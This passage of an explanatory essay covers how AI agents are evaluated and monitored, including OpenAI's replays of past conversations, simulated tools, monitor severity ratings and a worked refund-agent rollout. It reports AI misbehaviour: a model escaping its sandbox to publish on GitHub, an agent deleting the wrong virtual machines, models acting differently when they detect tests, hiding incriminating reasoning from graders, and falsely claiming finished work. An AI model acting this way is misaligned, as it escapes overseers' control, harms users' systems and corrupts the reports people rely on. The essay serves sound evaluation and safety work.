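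OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a better test of a related tool, a monitor that rates the behaviour of the company's internal coding agents from 0 to 4 for severity. OpenAI took transcripts at severity 3, removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95% of them at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, so more than half of these cases would probably not have reached them. The company is working on a further stage that shows staff unusual cases with lower ratings.

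Any team with a list of known failures could run this kind of test. The shop could delete "refunds the wrong order" from its grader's instructions and see whether the grader still flags the toaster refund. The result would probably overstate the grader's ability to catch new failures, because the list contains only failures that somebody has managed to recognise.

### When a model recognises a test

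Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the eval measures the wrong thing. Suppose the refund agent makes false promises in 4% of the conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of an eval's tasks, the eval will find a rate of

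0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 4% = 1.15%

although the real rate is close to 4%.

The bias can also go the other way. A March 2026 OpenAI post describes "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor it. A model may correctly work out that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and then follow a dangerous instruction it should have refused. This reasoning can become more common without anyone training for it. Over one stage of training that included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

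Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether a transcript was a test, and they searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested and for metagaming.

| Transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
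| Evals for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The simulated traffic was much closer to real use than these evals were, but the comparison is easier than it looks because most of the evals weren't designed to resemble ordinary conversations. OpenAI points out that many of its own evals also start from real traffic and don't have this problem. The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and might detect that the earlier answers differ in style from its own.

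### Replaying an agent's work

Agent conversations are harder to replay than chats because agents' tools change external systems. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and by the time of the replay, the files and web pages have changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the team is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 transcripts of OpenAI employees working with the coding agent Codex and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each, while GPT-5.4 supplied the tools' replies. GPT-5.4 had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could run tests that needed no network on the copied code and return the true results, but it had to produce a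 plausible reply when GPT-5.5 made a call that the original agent had never made.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That depends on how good the judge is. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the result, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulation. In OpenAI's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol was also the judge, and it chose the simulated ending over the real one only 42% of the time. Either the stronger model was better at spotting simulations, or its work departed further from the original transcripts, which would leave the simulator more to invent.

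A simulated tool also can't contain a real weakness that nobody knows about. OpenAI's long-running model published its result on GitHub through a vulnerability in its sandbox. A simulation might have shown the model looking for a way out, but whether it found one would have depended on what the simulator made up.

Some evidence suggests that the agent forecasts are still useful. When GPT-5.4 redid its own work with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severity 3 actions, which are those a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size in its employees' real use. In one case, Sol had permission to delete three virtual machines, couldn't find them, and ran a destructive clean-up on three others. However, some of the replayed conversations came from employees already using an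 early version of Sol, so this was only partly a forecast.

OpenAI ran more than 54,000 simulated Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Graders rely on that reasoning to detect many kinds of deception, so some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour that they no longer detect.

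### Rare failures and changing users

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, evaluators would have to replay about 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at that rate at least once.

To catch rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then adjusting the measured failure rate to account for this. If one wrong refund occurs per 100,000 conversations, always among the 1% in which a customer has two recent orders, the rate within that group is 1 in 1,000. A replay of 10,000 conversations from that group should therefore contain about ten cases, while a random sample would need about a million conversations to find as many. The team multiplies the rate it finds by 1% to get the overall rate. But it has to suspect that two recent orders are risky, so it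 still needs to imagine the failure in advance. OpenAI itself regards the method as an addition to adversarial testing.

The replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show how a customer would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, though it may help more with failures that build up slowly.

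Past conversations can also become a poor guide when people start using a model differently, as OpenAI had already seen when many more people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. If the shop's new agent can cancel subscriptions and the old one couldn't, few past customers will have asked for that, so the replay will contain few chances to cancel the wrong one. The four GPT-5 releases were similar enough for old conversations to work fairly well, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming they will work as well when a model gains substantially new abilities.

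### Public conversations for outside auditors

OpenAI's conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

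The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

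*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Given WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though people wrote those messages before the model existed. An auditor could have found calculator hacking without access to OpenAI's data, if the auditor's search recognised it.

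WildChat is much weaker at predicting the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors in six such categories at about 37 times those in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, so the two figures presumably use different measures. The weakness isn't surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

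Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found something wrong with their answers. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. This could mean that ordinary chats can be used to predict how a model will behave in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll think it equally possible that both rankings mostly reflect the models' general quality. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models.

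No independent team appears to have replicated the forecasts. Outsiders could repeat the WildChat replays with any model they can access through an API, but only the company that runs a model can compare the results with what its users experienced.

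## A release process for a refund agent, worked through

Each method so far catches some failures and misses others, so a team has to combine them. Suppose the shop has grown to 200,000 customer sessions a day and wants to move its refund agent to a newer model. The shop doesn't know yet that the new model makes the toaster mistake in one session in 10,000. When a kettle is past its refund window, the agent sometimes refunds another recent order that cost the same.

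*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, that some keep old models running because a newer one can break prompts and harnesses built around the old one's behaviour.

The shop's plan has eight parts. The costs, which are invented, are 10 cents per trial or replayed session and one cent per session the monitor checks.

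| Stage | What the team runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tests | Unit, property-based and replay tests of the tools and harness | A few minutes |
| Regression evals | 200 tasks, five trials each | $100 |
| Capability evals | 50 hard tasks, ten trials each | $50 |
| Open-ended search | Three people try to make the agent fail for two days | Six days of work |
| Replay | The new model's answers in 50,000 past sessions | $5,000 |
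| Staged rollout | 1% of sessions for 15 days, then 10%, then all | More than two weeks' delay |
| Monitoring | A second model checks every session | $20 a day at first, $2,000 at full release |
| Transcript reading | 100 random sessions a day, three minutes each | Five hours a day |

### Tests before release

The exact tests cover the shop's own code, which the upgrade doesn't touch, so they should all pass. They confirm that the refund tool still rejects excessive amounts and repeat payments. They can't catch the toaster mistake, because the tool receives a valid request for an order the customer really placed, at the right price.

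The regression evals show whether the new model still handles the 200 tasks. The team should run them once with the old prompt and once with a prompt revised for the new model, which doubles the cost to $200. Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) reports that each model in Claude Code now has its own system prompt, and that the Claude Code team cut the prompt for the newest models by 80% after finding that it constrained them too much. One old instruction required Claude to verify every front-end change, even if the user only wanted a quick wording change.

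The suite also needs tasks in which the agent should refuse a refund. If every task ends in a refund, a model that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. Anthropic faced the same risk when it built evals for web search, so it included questions Claude should look up and others it should answer from memory. None of the shop's 200 tasks includes a second recent purchase, though, so the toaster mistake can't occur in them.

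The capability evals help the team decide whether the upgrade is worthwhile. They might show, for example, that the new model can refund one item from a discounted bundle. A low score may be due to a flaw in the eval. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, where one grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such errors and used a less restrictive harness.

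Open-ended search can find failures that nobody has listed. If three people hold 300 conversations in two days and make only ordinary requests, they have only a 3% chance of seeing the toaster mistake. They have to try unusual combinations instead, such as a late return from a customer with several recent orders.

An experiment by Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, illustrates why testing odd combinations is useful. They gave four small commercial models examples of reckless financial advice, then asked about unrelated matters such as a nephew's allergic reaction to peanuts. The examples alone had almost no effect. When the system prompt also told the models to follow the pattern of the examples, the share of harmful or misleading answers rose from 0% to 83% for Gemini-3-flash and from 0% to 11% for Claude-3-haiku. The percentages are rough because there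 were only 18 answers per condition, but a test suite of financial questions would have missed the harmful answers on other subjects.

Replaying past sessions is the step most likely to reveal the failure before release. If the simulation is accurate enough, the toaster mistake should occur about five times in 50,000 sessions. But the shop's grader checks only that the amount is right, a refund record exists and the email is polite, so those sessions pass and the team approves the release.

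### What a 1% release can show

At 1% of traffic, the new model handles 2,000 sessions a day. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 sessions, which takes 15 days. A larger share of traffic shortens the wait but exposes more sessions to the failure if the team reacts slowly. Suppose the team needs two days to notice the first failure and withdraw the model.

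| Share of sessions | Sessions a day | Time for a 95% chance of one failure | Further failures during the two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 15 days | 0.4 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 100% | 200,000 | Under 4 hours | 40 |

The first failure comes after an average of 10,000 sessions on the new version, whatever share of traffic it receives. A staged rollout therefore limits how many wrong refunds follow the first one before somebody reacts, but it doesn't prevent the first. If nobody notices that one, the small share only delays the damage.

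Measuring a change in the rate of a rare failure takes far longer than seeing one example. Suppose the old model already promised refunds it couldn't pay in one session in 10,000, and the new model does so in two in 10,000. Even if the team knows the old model's rate well from the other 99% of traffic, it needs about 158,000 sessions with the new model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 5% significance. That takes 79 days at 1% of traffic and about eight at 10%. The team can therefore catch gross faults in the first stage and compare rates in the second.

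The 1% should be a random sample of all customers, because volunteers and staff may not write the long, angry messages that cause trouble. Some failures also take time to appear. A customer may not notice a missing refund until her next bank statement. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose developers learn of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

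### A thousand false alarms

Someone or something has to notice the failures that occur. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of failures that happen once in 10,000 sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good sessions. Of 100,000 sessions, 10 go wrong and 99,990 don't, so the monitor raises

0.90 × 10 = 9 true alarms

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The monitor classifies about 99% of sessions correctly, but fewer than one alarm in 100 is real because the failure is so rare. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, since catching all ten failures would add only one true alarm to the thousand false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove 900 of those false alarms.

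During the first stage, the monitor raises about 20 alarms a day, which one person can read in an hour. At full release it raises about 2,000, which would take 100 hours a day to read. The first stage is therefore the only time the shop can check every alarm by hand, and the team should use it to find out what causes false alarms. The person checking will still see about 110 false alarms for each real one, and may start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

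The first stage must also run longer if the monitor misses one failure in ten. It then needs about 33,000 sessions, or nearly 17 days, for a 95% chance that the monitor flags at least one failure.

Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have experts review the sessions where the judging model has low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because the judge can be confident and wrong. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need*, by the AI product specialists Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, also suggests reviewing long exchanges, repeated questions and signs of frustration. These help find unhappy customers, but not the one whose toaster the agent refunded, because she has her money and gives the agent a thumbs-up.

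The 90% is also too optimistic for a failure that nobody has described to the monitor. The shop gave its monitor the same instructions as its replay grader, so the monitor approves the toaster refunds too.

### Reading what the agent did

A person who reads whole transcripts can notice a problem they have no name for. Jackson and Khan built an agent to analyse Airbnb listings in New York and asked it whether prices differed significantly between the city's boroughs. The agent ran a statistical test using the number of boroughs, five, as the sample size instead of the number of listings. The code ran without errors and the answer looked plausible, so a monitor that counts errors would have missed the mistake, but a reader who knows statistics would see it at once.

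Reading random transcripts is a poor way to find rare failures. At 100 a day, the shop's staff read 1,500 in the first 15 days, which gives them a 14% chance of seeing a toaster refund. A problem that affects 1% of sessions has a 95% chance of appearing in the first 300 transcripts. So random reading helps staff find common problems that no grader covers, and discover when a grader is wrong. Anthropic doesn't take eval scores at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts.

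Estimates of how much time this work takes vary. Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, quotes Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on the subject with Shreya Shankar, as saying that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of development time in their projects. Lenny's Newsletter advertises an interview with both of them as covering techniques that take 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. Those 30 minutes cover only upkeep, but that is enough time to read ten transcripts at three minutes each.

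### From one wrong refund to a regression eval

In the third week, an accountant comparing refunds with warehouse records notices a refund for a toaster whose owner never complained about it. The team stops the rollout and finds the transcript. Turning the transcript into a regression eval takes several steps.

1. Reproduce the failure. The team restores the customer's orders as they were, gives the agent the same messages and runs the session 20 times. The agent refunds the toaster in six of them. If it never did, a later pass would be no evidence of a repair.
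2. Work out what the failure depends on. By changing one detail at a time, the team finds that it needs a refusal, a second recent order and equal prices. The kettle doesn't matter.
3. Write several tasks. The team makes 20 variants with different products, prices and wording. In some, the customer really does want her money back for the second item, so an agent that never touches a second order also fails.
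4. Write the grader. Code compares the order number in the refund record with the order in the complaint. The team checks that it fails the original transcript and passes a correct solution.
5. Set eight variants aside. Whoever repairs the agent sees only the other 12.

The team might fix this by adding a rule to the refund tool that the order must match the one in the complaint. They then run all 20 variants five times each. If none of the 100 trials fails, the failure rate in these situations could still be as high as 3%, but that is a clear improvement on six failures in 20. The team can also compare the order numbers in every live session, which costs almost nothing and raises very few false alarms.

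When a code change causes an incident, the Claude Code team similarly adds that change to the evals for its automated code reviewer. It also builds evals from users' complaints, such as that Claude tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu told Willison that this is "not 100% coverage".

### Patching the exact case

A hurried team would save the one transcript as a test and add a line to the prompt: "If the complaint is about a kettle, never refund a toaster." The test passes from then on. But if complaints about late kettles account for 2% of these mistakes, the new line only reduces wrong refunds at full release from 20 a day to 19.6.

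Jackson and Khan call the general problem the test contamination trap. When a team edits its agent to fix particular test cases, the tests begin to measure whether the agent has memorised the answers. They consider any targeted prompt change based on failed tests dangerous and recommend keeping a separate test set that nobody looks at during development. Following this advice strictly would prevent the shop from fixing the toaster mistake, since every such fix starts from a particular failure. Setting variants aside is a reasonable compromise, because the team can study 12 cases closely and still use the other eight to check whether the fix generalises.

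However, if the team tries ten repairs and keeps whichever does best on those eight, the eight have become part of development and the team needs new ones.

Narrow patches also accumulate. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 12% of 33 deployed agents had system prompts over 10,000 tokens, and interviews suggested that long prompts often grow as teams add safeguards and exceptions. The 80% cut to Claude Code's prompt suggests that a newer model may not need much of this text.

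### When the suite always passes

After a year of such work, the shop's suite might contain 440 tasks, and the agent might pass almost all of them on every run. A regression suite should produce this result, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Suppose 1% of sessions involve situations the suite doesn't cover, and the agent gets half of them wrong. The agent would then fail in 1,000 sessions a day, even if it passed every task in the suite.

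A suite can also pass because it no longer detects failures. In *Eval Theatre*, the product blogger Steve (2026) proposes a simple check, which is to put a repaired failure back into a test copy of the agent and see whether the score falls. The shop could remove its rule about matching orders from the test copy and run the 20 variants again. Steve also asks teams to name the last decision that an eval changed. If nobody can, the team probably runs the suite out of habit.

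O'Reilly recommends retiring measures that always pass, or running them less often. This makes sense for capability evals but is riskier for regression evals such as the toaster tasks, which should pass every time until a change breaks them. Each task costs 50 cents per run, so the shop would save little by dropping them.

The labour costs more. If the shop extends its refund window from 30 to 45 days, every task whose correct answer was a refusal on day 31 is now wrong, and somebody has to find and fix them all. Anthropic tried several arrangements and had most success with a dedicated team that maintains the eval software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. Automated graders need upkeep too. Yan writes in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* that they amplify a team's existing work of sampling and labelling outputs but don't replace it.

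### Layers with the same hole

Anthropic compares a combination of methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each method is a slice with holes in it, and a failure that slips through one slice meets the next. The comparison is encouraging if the holes are in different places. Suppose four layers each miss 20% of failures, independently of one another. The share that gets past all four is

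0.2⁴ = 0.16%

Now suppose that 5% of failures are of a kind none of the layers can recognise. Each layer misses about 16% of the others, so it still misses 20% overall, and measured alone it looks exactly as good as before. But the share that gets past all four is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ ≈ 5.1%

which is about 32 times as much. A fifth layer with the same blind spot would leave it at 5%.

The toaster mistake is a failure of this kind. The regression tasks, the replay grader, the monitor and the customer's thumbs-up all treat a correct amount and a satisfied customer as success. The accountant caught the mistake because she was asking a different question and had different information, the warehouse records. A sycophantic version of GPT-4o got through evaluation in much the same way, when OpenAI used users' approval both to help train the model and to judge the result.

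O'Reilly warns that a language model used as a judge may have the same blind spots as the model it grades, and Steve notes that such judges tend to be generous towards text written by models. Jackson and Khan first used a language model to grade the answers in their experiment on reckless advice, but its grades differed so much from their own reading that they graded the answers by hand.

A team can measure some of the overlap by planting 100 known failures in transcripts and giving the transcripts to both the replay grader and the monitor. If each misses 20 and the misses are independent, about four failures should get past both. If 15 do, the second layer adds little, and the money is better spent on a code check, a judge from another company or a person with access to other records. The overlap is probably larger for failures that nobody has described yet.

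The Swiss cheese comparison also leaves out when each check happens. The tests and the replay run before a customer is affected, while the monitor and the accountant find errors after the money has gone. Finding an error late is tolerable when it is a refund for a $40 toaster. If an agent can delete a customer's account or wire $50,000, the check has to come before the action.

### What teams do in practice

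Few teams seem to have a process this thorough. Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025, and 86 of them were about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those included an answer to the question about evaluation methods.

| Method | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|
| People check the output | 74% |
| A language model judges it | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

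With so few answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Of the 20 teams interviewed separately, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own test sets.

Most of these agents work under closer supervision than the shop's. In the survey, 68% of 60 deployed agents took at most about ten steps before a person stepped in. When a nurse or an engineer approves each result, that review serves as the test, so a missing eval suite matters less. The shop can't have people approve 200,000 sessions a day, so it can't go without an eval suite.

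*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. In 17 of them (63%), respondents had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved the product. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. The paper introduces a benchmark meant to fill this gap, so its researchers have a reason to emphasise the gap.

Both samples are small and non-random. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through events and contacts around the University of California, Berkeley, and warn against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry. Practice may also have changed since. Steve wrote in August 2026 that serious AI products without an eval suite had become uncommon, and that the usual problem was now a suite nobody could interpret. He gives no figures, and such a suite might not count as a benchmark in the earlier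 study.

### The dispute over formal evals

In 2025, people who build AI products argued over whether they needed formal evals or could rely on using the product and judging for themselves. Claude Code was the favourite example of the second approach. On the Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code*, Boris Cherny said the agent searches code with ordinary search commands instead of a prepared index because ordinary search had outperformed everything else "by a lot". When the hosts asked on which benchmark, he said there were some internal ones but that it was "mostly vibes".

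Willison, by contrast, called a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and those whose makers just hope they will work.

Some participants in the debate over evals and A/B testing sold one or the other. In September 2025, *Any model in your CLI*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, linked to two opposing posts. The technology chief of Raindrop, which sells A/B testing, wrote a post asking who needs evals. The head of Braintrust, which sells evals, wrote the other, arguing that A/B testing can't keep up with AI.

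The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggest. Even hacktrace, whose *Evals are a scam and we're being gaslit* criticizes companies that sell dashboards, recommends that teams build their own evals and measure the difference between two versions with a standard statistical test. Shankar, whom Steve quotes, thinks many opponents of evals had done them badly and then stopped trusting them. Badam thinks teams don't have to choose between evals and production monitoring.

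Cherny's example supports relying on judgement when the difference between options is large. A few experienced users will notice if one search method is much better than another, just as a few dozen trials are enough to detect a large drop in success. But those users won't notice a fall in the success rate from 93% to 90%. Claude Code's developers also use their product all day and can usually tell whether the code it writes works. Steve argues that a lot of advice about evals comes from coding agents and transfers badly to other fields, because doctors, for instance, don't test a clinical tool between patients.

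According to Anthropic, the Claude Code team began with feedback from staff and users, then added evals for narrow matters such as concision, and later for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering. It still tries new features on Anthropic's employees first, and releases only those that enough of them keep using. Continued use is a sensible way to judge whether people want a feature, but it would be a bad test of a refund agent, because customers would keep using one that paid them too much.

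The shop's staff don't spend their days asking for refunds, so they can't judge the agent from their own use. They need formal evals to detect small changes in its success rate, and someone still has to read transcripts alongside the order records to find mistakes like the toaster refund.
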